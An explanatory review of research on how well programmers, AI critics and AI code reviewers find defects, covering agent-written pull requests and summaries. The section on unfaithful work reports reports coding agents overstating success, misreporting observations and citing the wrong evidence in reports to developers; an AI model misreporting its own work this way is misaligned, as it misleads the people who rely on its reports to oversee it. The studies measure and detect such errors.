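Drill-down lets a reader compare a description with the code beneath it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers make this kind of comparison. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with its documentation and an assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They could assume that the function itself worked. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment that matched the assertion exactly, omitted a condition, added one, or did both.

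One function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. An incorrect assertion compares the result with a sorted list of every item in the first list that also occurs in the second. If 1 occurs twice in the first list and also occurs in the second, this sorted list contains 1 twice, so the assertion fails on the correct result. The assertion looks plausible because it mentions sorting and both lists, as the documentation does. In separate sessions, ten developers reasoned aloud and often matched parts of the assertion against the documentation in this way, which helps explain why they overlooked some errors.

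| Assertion | Judged accurately | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | about 4 out of 5 |
| Incorrect | 49% | about 4 out of 5 |

The participants did no better than chance on the incorrect assertions, and were just as confident about them as about the correct ones. The earlier claimcheck example had 1,000 formal properties, of which about 267 were faulty. Programmers with the participants' error rates would approve about 136 of the faulty properties and reject about 191 of the sound ones. Based on its results in Dafny, claimcheck would approve 15 faulty properties and reject 61 sound ones. The comparison is rough, because the languages and the errors were different, but it gives little reason to think a person's approval is more reliable than claimcheck's.

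Plain-English comments did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate comments lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. Participants could see the assertion and could have caught any mismatch, but this did not protect them from a bad description. The functions were also short. An auditor who opens a long file after reading a misleading summary has more to compare and probably less patience.

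Participants also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. Their ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with the number of deliberate bugs the assertion could detect, so participants had a slight sense of which assertions were stronger.

### Recognising a bug in the right place

Search benchmarks count a success when a tool returns the right file or function. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) studied whether a person then recognises the bug. Their participants were graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. The students used Tarantula, a tool that runs a program's tests and lists its lines in order of suspicion. A line ranks high if failing tests tend to run it and passing tests don't. Clicking on a line opened the code at that point.

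In the main experiment, 24 students worked on two bugs. One was in the game Tetris, where square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. The other was in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines that reads data files. Everyone received a description of each failure and a way to reproduce it, and had 30 minutes per bug. One group had the tool for Tetris, and the other had it for NanoXML.

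| Bug | Average time with the ranked list | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12 min 42 s | 14 min 14 s |
| NanoXML | 20 min 16 s | 22 min 30 s |
| Tetris, only the ten students who fixed both bugs | 8 min 51 s | 14 min 28 s |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. It suggests that the tool helps skilled programmers with an easy bug, but the finding is weaker because the group was chosen by its results. In an earlier run with 34 students, the tool also had a significant benefit on Tetris. The tool made no clear difference on NanoXML, the harder bug.

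The most relevant result for auditors is that, of the ten students who clicked on the faulty line in the list, only one stopped using the tool there. The other nine continued for another ten minutes on average. Some may have recognised the bug and wanted to rule out other causes, but most had evidently not seen enough to be sure. The students had also watched the program fail, so they knew what they were looking for. An auditor who has seen no complaint about day 30 has to recognise `days < 30` in `refunds.py` as a mistake without that clue.

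Students rarely went down the list in order. They jumped around it, looking for lines that fitted their idea of the cause. In Tetris, they could look for words such as "rotation" or "square" and ignore the lines that drew the board. This probably explains why the exact ranking seemed to matter little. When Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th to 35th place for some of ten additional students, four of them worked around the change by opening a higher-ranked line in the same function. Ten students are too few to rule out an effect of ranking, but their behavior shows how much people rely on the symptom to choose among suggestions.

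Many students wanted to know which function a line belonged to and why the tool had listed it, and a good summary could provide both. The list also helped students avoid a wrong fix, a benefit that the times don't measure. Several students without the tool stopped the Tetris blocks from rising by changing the rotation code, but didn't correct the real fault, which was a wrong setting for the square block. Nobody who fixed the bug with the tool proposed that change.

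A small experiment in *MintHint* (2013) measured fault finding and repair separately. Users had fifteen minutes to study the program before they began, and a list of suspicious statements that always included the faulty one. They identified the faulty statement in eight of ten tasks and repaired the program in six.

Tools that search from a bug report leave people with even more to do. Wang, Parnin and Orso studied such tools with developers in *Evaluating the usefulness of IR-based fault localization techniques* (2015). IR, or information retrieval, is the word-matching search described earlier. According to *The Forgotten Role of Search Queries in IR-based Bug Localization* (2021), their study showed that tools such as BugLocator perform poorly when the bug report makes a poor query. Wang and colleagues also objected that these tools return whole files, which leaves developers with a lot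 of code to read before they reach the bug. Most of the summary-based searches described earlier also return files.

### When localisation helped more

Later work with professionals was more encouraging. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, gave 36 developers four real bugs each, drawn from a set of 16 in four open-source Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. The team used simulated lists of ten suspicious lines rather than the output of an actual tool. The faulty line ranked in the top five on the "accurate" list and between sixth and tenth on the "mediocre" list.

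| What the developers had | Average time to find and fix a bug |
|---|---|
| Accurate list | 11 minutes |
| Mediocre list | 16 minutes |
| No list | 26 minutes |

Both lists saved a substantial amount of time, and both differences were statistically significant. The developers got only passing and failing tests, with no description of the bug, so their situation was closer to an auditor's than the students' was. However, they still knew from the failing tests that something was wrong and had an example of it.

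The lists were unusually good because they were short and always contained the fault, so a developer who had ruled out nine lines could be certain about the tenth. In the earlier NanoXML task, the faulty line ranked 83rd, and several students abandoned the list because too many of its suggestions were irrelevant. An auditor's list will probably resemble the NanoXML list, because false alarms can far outnumber real defects when most of the code is sound.

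Xia and colleagues also discuss an experiment that found no benefit. Xie and colleagues gave undergraduates 17 debugging tasks on programs of 17 to 500 lines and concluded that such a tool could weaken their ability to detect faults. People hardly need a tool to find a faulty line in a 17-line program, so the professionals' results are more relevant to large systems. Together, these experiments suggest that pointing people to the right place can more than halve their work if they have evidence of a failure and a list they can trust.

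### How much people find in raw code

Reviewers who read the code itself also miss problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience review Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The team had planted 48 problems across twelve programs. Reviewers who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted problems in each program. Kemerer and Paulk reported a similar rate, more than half, for programmers who reviewed their own code slowly.

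Most of the planted problems, about 78% in Java and 64% in Python, made the code harder to understand or maintain, for example through duplicated code or a comment that didn't match the code. The rest affected what the program did. For example, a function meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. Reviewers might find faults that affect behaviour more or less easily than untidy code, so 50% is only a rough benchmark for an audit.

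The programs averaged about 250 lines and unaided reviews averaged 42 minutes, or roughly 360 lines an hour. At that pace, reviewing the 1.1 million lines of DNext would take about 3,000 hours, and the reviewers might still miss half of the problems. Summaries can be worth using even if they don't reveal every defect, since reviewers already miss many without them. But nobody has measured what share of defects people find from layered summaries.

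### Starting from an AI review

Tufano and colleagues also had the developers review programs with the help of an existing review. In some cases, ChatGPT, running GPT-4, had written that review. In others, the researchers had written a review that pointed out every planted problem and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated. The developers did 24 reviews with each kind of help and 24 without any.

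| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems the developer added (average) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. Instead they reached 50%, the same as developers who started without a review. The problems that ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, which would explain some of the shortfall. But the developers also added fewer problems of their own to the reviews, and Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review had influenced where they looked.

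The extra problems in the ChatGPT-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the additional problems found by unaided reviewers averaged 1.8, and those from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's suggestions was to add comments to code that was already fairly clear. ChatGPT's review of the number converter missed the mistake in base 16.

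Neither kind of AI review saved time. Average review time rose by about a quarter of an hour, but developers varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. Reviewers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. Confidence hardly changed, even among developers who started with a complete review. Tufano and colleagues suggest that a list of problems doesn't help anyone understand a program, and that adding a summary might.

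GPT-4 is an old model, and the complete review gives an idea of what a much better one could achieve. It doubled the share of planted problems that the final reviews included, the largest improvement in any of these experiments, and added about fifteen minutes. The developers were right to keep almost all of its comments, because all of them were true. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a few false ones.

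### Where the reviewers looked

Developers commented on 484 different lines across the 24 unaided reviews, compared with 371 when given ChatGPT's reviews and 407 when given the complete reviews. In one example, three unaided reviewers of the same program raised eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments raised only three such problems.

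This matters more when several people audit the same system. If two reviewers look in the same places because they read the same summary or AI review, the second may add almost nothing. A team could give its members different starting points, or have some of them begin with the code.

The order of the files can affect which bugs reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files that came first. A tree of summaries also puts files and directories in some order. If `payments` always comes after `accounts` and `catalogue`, every auditor who starts at the top may give it less attention, regardless of what its summary contains.

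Steering can be useful when it points reviewers to something they usually forget. In another experiment that Tufano and colleagues describe, Spadini and colleagues showed some of 85 reviewers comments that earlier reviewers had supposedly left. The comments helped them find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Hanam and colleagues tested a tool that traces which other parts of a program a change affects. The 11 participants reviewed faster and found more bugs with it. The tool reported how the change affected the program's behaviour, which a general account of a file's purpose usually omits.

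In interviews for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers most often asked for clearer summaries at the start of a review and for explanations on demand. Ten developers then tried two forms of AI assistance, one of which responded only when asked. With that version, they kept to their usual routine and examined all of the code, without unconsciously depending on hints from the AI. The experiment studied how developers experienced the assistance, so it can't show which version helps them find more defects. But it does suggest that an opening summary could narrow what reviewers examine afterwards.

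Extra material also takes time to check, whether or not the reviewer needs it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a five-week randomised trial with working engineers in late 2024. When a reviewer left a comment, an AI wrote a code change to address it. Reviews took longer when more of these changes were visible, and feedback from the engineers suggests that reviewers felt responsible for checking them. In a second trial, the team kept the changes collapsed unless a reviewer opened them, and the delay disappeared. Layered summaries could likewise hide their lower levels until someone asks for them.

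Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before reading the AI's comments. This order would preserve the variety of unaided reviews and still let the AI add what the reviewer missed, but they did not test it. It also cannot be used for a system that nobody has time to read in full.

### From summaries to critiques

The book-summarising experiment by Wu and colleagues is one of the few in which people worked with a tree of summaries. A person judging a high-level summary could compare it with the summaries directly below it, so the model's work on small parts of the book helped people judge its work on larger parts. The model, a version of GPT-3, matched the quality of human-written summaries for about 5% of books. Another model used the summaries to answer questions about the stories and was competitive with other systems on a standard test.

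This method can catch mistakes the model makes when combining summaries, but it can't reveal details missing from the lowest-level summaries. The reviewers also judged only whether a summary described a novel well, whereas an auditor has to judge whether the code itself contains mistakes.

Researchers have since used trees of summaries for oversight in other settings, such as Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, described earlier. OpenAI meanwhile worked on critiques, in which a model comments on what may be wrong with a piece of work. The refund file illustrates how the two differ:

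| | Shop that pays on day 30 | Shop that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Works out refunds under the 30-day returns policy." | "Works out refunds under the 30-day returns policy." |
| Critique | No problem reported. | "Returns on day 30 get no refund, but the policy seems to include that day." |

A summary has to cover everything a file does, and most of that is irrelevant to any defect. A critique can leave out the parts that seem to work, so it has room for the detail that matters. It also gives the reader a specific claim to check. Anyone who can read the function and the shop's terms could confirm the critique in the table within a few minutes, but a reader with only the summary would have to think of day 30 on their own.

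Asking for a critique also changes what a model looks for. In Twist and Zhang's repair experiment, models often failed to report a bug when asked only to summarise, but did much better when told that a bug was present. But if a critic leaves no comments on a file, the file may be sound or the critic may have missed a defect, and the reader learns nothing about what the file does. An auditor who wants to compare the code with a promise that the critic was not given still needs a description of the code's behaviour.

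### Training a model to find faults

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to critique code in order to help the people who rate chatbots' answers during training. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, so if raters overlook a bug, the model may learn to write faulty code. A critic could point out the bug before the rater scores the answer.

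The critics were language models trained on human ratings of their critiques. On code with naturally occurring mistakes by a language model, raters preferred a model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that people had rated as flawless. Most of those examples did not involve code.

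However, the critics sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and invented fewer. The contractors therefore seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting false claims. This differs from what auditors usually expect to contribute, and it depends on their checking each claim properly.

Results are less favourable on real projects. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 739 comments in which human reviewers had suggested changes to 240 pull requests, then had ChatGPT-4 review the same pull requests. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the people had, but found only 10% of the problems they had raised. Human reviewers know a project's history and conventions, which a model reviewing a single change may not. The comparison also doesn't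 credit ChatGPT for any real problems that the people missed, and current models are far more capable. Still, it shows that a large number of comments is not evidence of a thorough review.

### Invented problems and over-reliance

Checking a false critique wastes time, and accepting one may lead someone to change working code and introduce a defect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could judge whether code met its requirements. The models tended to criticise correct code, and more elaborate instructions could make this worse. Such instructions could also lead a model to justify a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that did not reflect the code. This kind of explanation is harder to dismiss than an obvious error, especially for someone who has not yet opened the file.

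Experts don't always check an AI's claims about code themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers from the Nature family of journals. Some of the reviews reported faults in the code behind a paper. Several scientists were impressed, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. But another admitted, "I didn't manually go through the code to verify the claim." The same scientist had checked other claims by asking Claude Code, an AI coding agent. This may be a sensible use of time, but it replaces the human check with a second AI opinion. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often experts skip the check.

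In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers kept an average of 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported. This suggests over-reliance, though most of those problems may have been genuine, if minor. Kaufman and Murali's results are clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because an inaccurate comment made programmers more confident than no comment did.

Reviewers say that they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests that they believed came from a person or from an AI:

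| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause a review because it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The second row shows that respondents relied less on test coverage for AI-written code and more on working through important cases themselves. For the refund function, that would mean choosing a return date, such as day 30, and tracing what the code does with it. A summary can help a reader choose the cases, but the reader has to open the code to work through them unless the summary records the exact condition.

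Developers' stated caution about AI-written code may not affect their decisions. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to code. Labelling a change as AI-written or human-written made no statistically clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. In a smaller laboratory study by Tang and others, 28 students put more effort into checking and repairing code when they knew that a model had written it, and did better on some measures. The benefit of knowing who or what wrote the code therefore seems to depend on the task.

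Warnings are similarly limited. The participants in Virk and Liu's experiment knew that any answer might contain mistakes and had money at stake, but they still missed serious flaws. A warning that applies equally to every file gives an auditor no reason to check one more carefully than another. A critique does give a reason, which is its main advantage, but an auditor who accepts critiques without opening the code is also relying on the critic to have reported every flaw.

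## Summaries and review where AI agents write the code

In practice, the summary reviewers see most often is the description an AI agent attaches to its own pull request. It covers one change instead of a whole system, and the model that wrote the code also wrote the description. Much of the independent research on these descriptions uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to August 2025, so current agents may write better descriptions.

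### How often the description is wrong

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, gave 23,247 of these pull requests a score for how well the description fits the code:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

The three parts measure whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of files it mentions changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. Of the pull requests, 406 (1.7%) scored below 0.61, which counted as a serious mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

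This method detects only crude mismatches. Suppose an agent adds `refund_due` with the faulty `<` and writes "Adds refunds under the 30-day returns policy, with tests". If it did add tests, the description would score well despite the fault. The score also missed 45% of the mismatches that the team found by hand in a sample of 600.

Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it understated how much it had changed. Another 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

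Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the team's figures are about 62% and 82%. Many of the Copilot cases were probably abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer can reject a pull request that contains no code without reading it carefully. The mismatched pull requests that developers accepted took 55.8 hours on average to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others, but the first average is based on only 115 pull requests.

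*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared how well agents and people describe code changes in commits and pull requests. A commit is a saved set of edits with a short message, and a pull request consists of one or more commits. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68, where 1 means identical in meaning), but their descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). The differences are small, but combining several descriptions into one seems to be the harder step for agents, as it is in a hierarchical summary.

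### Checking each claim

Researchers find many more errors when they check a description claim by claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and Microsoft, examined 435 reports that agents gave developers during real programming sessions. They compared each claim with the agent's record of commands and results, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). These reports cover test results and deployments as well as code, so an agent has more to get wrong than in a pull-request description.

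To learn what kinds of error occur, the team also studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped a required step for some database tables |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
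| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check was for the old one |

(Some claims contained more than one type of error.) This collection includes only errors that users noticed, so the subtler ones are probably missing. The 37.24% figure doesn't have this problem, because the team checked those reports whether or not anyone had complained.

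About a fifth of the 339 claims overstated the conditions the code could handle, the type of error closest to the refund defect. In one case, an agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so nothing changed for the user. A reviewer who compared the agent's description with the edited line would have found them consistent, because the mistake was visible only in the code that called the service.

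Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's records, guided by the types of error the team had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The same model caught only 60% when the team asked it to find unfaithful claims without that guidance. Both versions had the full record of the session, but an auditor a year later may have only the code and the report.

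The problem may become relatively more important as agents improve. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an academic study with one co-author from Google, analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved an agent inaccurately reporting its own work. Objections became less frequent over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew.

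### Who reviews agents' changes

On GitHub, most agent-written changes in AIDev have no recorded human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, which gives a different impression:

| Pull requests | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
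|---|---|---|---|
| All agent-written | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, in the shared repositories | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Human-written, in the shared repositories | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Within the shared repositories, people reviewed almost the same share of agents' pull requests as of people's. The low overall figure for agents therefore seems to come mostly from projects that use agents and review few pull requests of any kind. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on people's pull requests. The remaining comments included thanks and one-word approvals, so a recorded human review may not mean that anyone read the code closely.

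Some people will also have read a change without leaving a comment. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) makes the same point about pull requests where an AI appears as both author and reviewer.

The speed of some decisions suggests that nobody read much of the code after the pull request opened. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that half of Codex's completed pull requests closed within 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would get through four lines in that time. Developers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, the highest rate of the five agents. Some developers may have read the code in another program first.

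Codex also used headings and lists in its descriptions more than any other agent. Watanabe and colleagues found that changes with better-structured descriptions got faster decisions, but they point out that those changes may have been simpler or better written.

When human reviewers do discuss AI-generated code, they tend to go through more rounds than they do for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which the difference was 11.8%.

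*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations have agents review their own code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained a model to review pull requests and uses it on all of the company's pull requests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) is the company's account of how the model works. The model comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

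The difference might mean that comments on agents' code are less accurate, or that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write. A change made in response to a comment doesn't prove that the code had a defect, since authors often use Codex to make these changes and an agent may follow a mistaken suggestion.

Nor does the figure of 36% show how many pull requests contain defects, because OpenAI designed the reviewer to withhold doubtful comments. It should comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

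benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it is more than about 21% likely to be correct. If the bug would take ten hours, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. An auditor of a payment system would therefore want to see many comments that would annoy a developer working on a minor tool. Users can adjust the threshold by giving the reviewer instructions, but a reviewer with a high threshold may leave no comments on a file even if it found possible problems there.

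Most earlier review tools gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

The refund function shows why access to other files can help in both ways. If an agent changed `refund_due` to count the 30 days from dispatch, a reviewer with only the changed lines would miss the conflict with another file that promises customers 30 days from delivery. The reviewer might also object that the function doesn't check for a missing return date, even though the calling code already does.

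This result is a reason not to withhold code from a reviewer, but it isn't a direct comparison of code with summaries. Summaries would provide much of the context that the restricted reviewer lacked, but few of the exact lines, and that reviewer had every changed line. A reviewer with the changed lines and good summaries might do well, but OpenAI did not report testing this. Some of the improvement may also have come from running the code rather than reading more of it.

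In a test on known problems from OpenAI's codebase, the reviewer found a smaller share of them in Codex's code than in human-written code. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when it had less time to think. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so shared blind spots could explain the gap. Even so, Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, based on how often its comments lead to changes.

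### Newer figures for AI review

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its weekly number of pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025. The company now recommends giving the reviewer written rules about each repository. According to *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026), a third-party blog post about OpenAI's tests, a leading model caught 58% of the project-specific requirements that experienced reviewers catch when it had no such rules, and 98% when it had them.

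This is an impressive improvement, but someone has to know each requirement, such as the shop's promise about day 30, and write it down.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar product that uses several agents to find problems and check them. The company's internal figures depend heavily on the size of the change:

| Size of pull request | Share with at least one finding | Average number of findings |
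|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Some may have ignored wrong findings without marking them, so the true error rate could be higher. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. This suggests people had been reviewing many changes lightly, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many defects both the people and the agents missed.

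### Coping with larger changes

Several companies describe reviewers falling behind. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, lines per change rose by 106% in a year and changes per developer by 51%. Together, these increases would mean about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes that reviewers looked at within a day fell.

In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati describe the same problem at Salesforce, where they work. The amount of code rose by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line pull request would take five hours to review. Reviews took longer overall, but the time spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with those changes.

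Salesforce responded with Prizm, a system that reorganises a pull request by purpose instead of listing its files one after another:

1. Prizm divides the change into pieces without splitting functions or other logical units.
2. It groups pieces that seem to serve the same purpose, then merges groups that depend on each other or overlap. For example, it can put a change to a refund calculation beside the change to the page that displays the refund.
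3. It adds relevant background, such as the original request, earlier pull requests and past defects.
4. It writes summaries of the groups in the pull-request description and puts warnings beside particular lines of code.

Of the systems that companies describe here, Prizm is the closest to layered summaries with drill-down. The grouping could help reviewers find defects in how two files fit together, and they can still open every line. However, the model decides which pieces belong together, so it could mistakenly separate two lines that conflict. Salesforce has published no figures on whether reviewers find more defects with Prizm.

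### Products that agents wrote

In some projects, people no longer try to read all the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work through roughly 1,500 pull requests.

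That works out at about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. Each would have needed almost twelve hours a day to read that much code at 200 lines an hour. The team made human review optional and had other agents do most of the reviewing. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, a case study of the same project, describes zero human code review as one of the team's basic rules.

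The engineers instead set priorities, turned users' feedback into criteria the product had to meet, and checked the results. They gave Codex access to the running application and its logs so that it could reproduce bugs and test its own fixes. They also wrote rules about how parts of the system may depend on each other, and automated checks enforce these rules. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but later it assigned that work to agents as well. People can review most of the resulting changes in under a minute.

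Hundreds of OpenAI staff have used the product, so the method can evidently produce working software. The team will learn of some defects from their complaints, but others could go unnoticed. For example, a shop's staff might use `refund_due` for months before a customer returned a coat on day 30, and that customer might accept the refusal without complaining.

Other developers describe similar changes in their own work. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, no longer recommends reading every generated line, but argues that every change still needs some review and a person responsible for releasing it. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, adopted a rule of reading no code and relies on tests, automated safeguards and monitoring. These are individual opinions, and neither developer measured how many defects the new approach lets through.

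### Guides to whole repositories

Lopopolo's team also kept a layered guide to its code. A single large instruction file had failed, partly because it quickly went out of date and nobody could check it automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to detailed documents on the product's design, requirements, security and other topics. Another document grades the quality of each part of the system. The guide resembles a tree of summaries, but it is mainly for agents, which need to find the right instructions before they start work.

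An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code's behaviour and proposes corrections. This keeps the guide accurate, but it could remove evidence that an auditor needs. Suppose a document states that the shop refunds returns through day 30, but the agent notices that `refund_due` only allows refunds through day 29. If the document is right and the agent changes it to match the code, the defect will be harder to find. The agent would first have to determine which is wrong.

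Other tools automatically write guides to almost any repository. DeepWiki, from the company that makes Devin, and Google's Code Wiki produce linked pages with diagrams and answer questions about the code. They are mainly for people finding their way around an unfamiliar project. CodeWiki, a separate research system, describes the parts of a repository and combines those descriptions into higher-level ones. Its developers had language models grade the results against checklists based on each project's official documentation. A good score on such a test, like the volunteers' ratings of file summaries, is weak evidence that a guide would reveal a defect.

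Nobody seems to have published a test of whether readers can find defects using any of these three guides. The closest evidence comes from Arman and Molybog's experiments with OpenWiki. Its guides left out important details of some files but accurately described a defect in another program.

Guides that people or agents have to update by hand can also become outdated. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) found that 63.2% of agents' pull requests in AIDev changed code without changing any documentation file. Many of these changes may not have needed new documentation, and the study could not count comments inside the code. Regenerating a guide after every change would keep it up to date, but it could still repeat what a misleading function name suggests.

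### Defects that nobody counts

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's study shows that records of real projects can easily mislead. Pull requests that included documentation had 79% more bug fixes in the following month than those that didn't, but they were also 3.9 times larger, so there was more code in them to fix. Among individual files, 15.3% of those changed without documentation needed a fix within a month, compared with 14.1% of those changed with it. Even this small difference may come from the type of work or the agent involved.

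Bug fixes are also a poor measure of how many bugs exist. If two shops have the same faulty refund function and only one audits its code, that shop will record a fix and appear to have had more defects. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI later needed bug fixes. This is encouraging, but the models that write the code were improving too, and the count excludes unnoticed bugs.

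Companies can get better evidence by testing a reviewer on defects that people missed. OpenAI describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past failures and had Codex review them. This method includes only defects that caused failures, but it doesn't treat a developer's approval as proof that the code was correct.

None of these companies reports assigning teams at random to work with or without summaries. The teams at Salesforce that adopted Prizm early may have been unusually careful or overloaded reviewers. If they now find more defects, the cause might be the summaries, the inline warnings, the added background or the extra attention that comes with a new tool.
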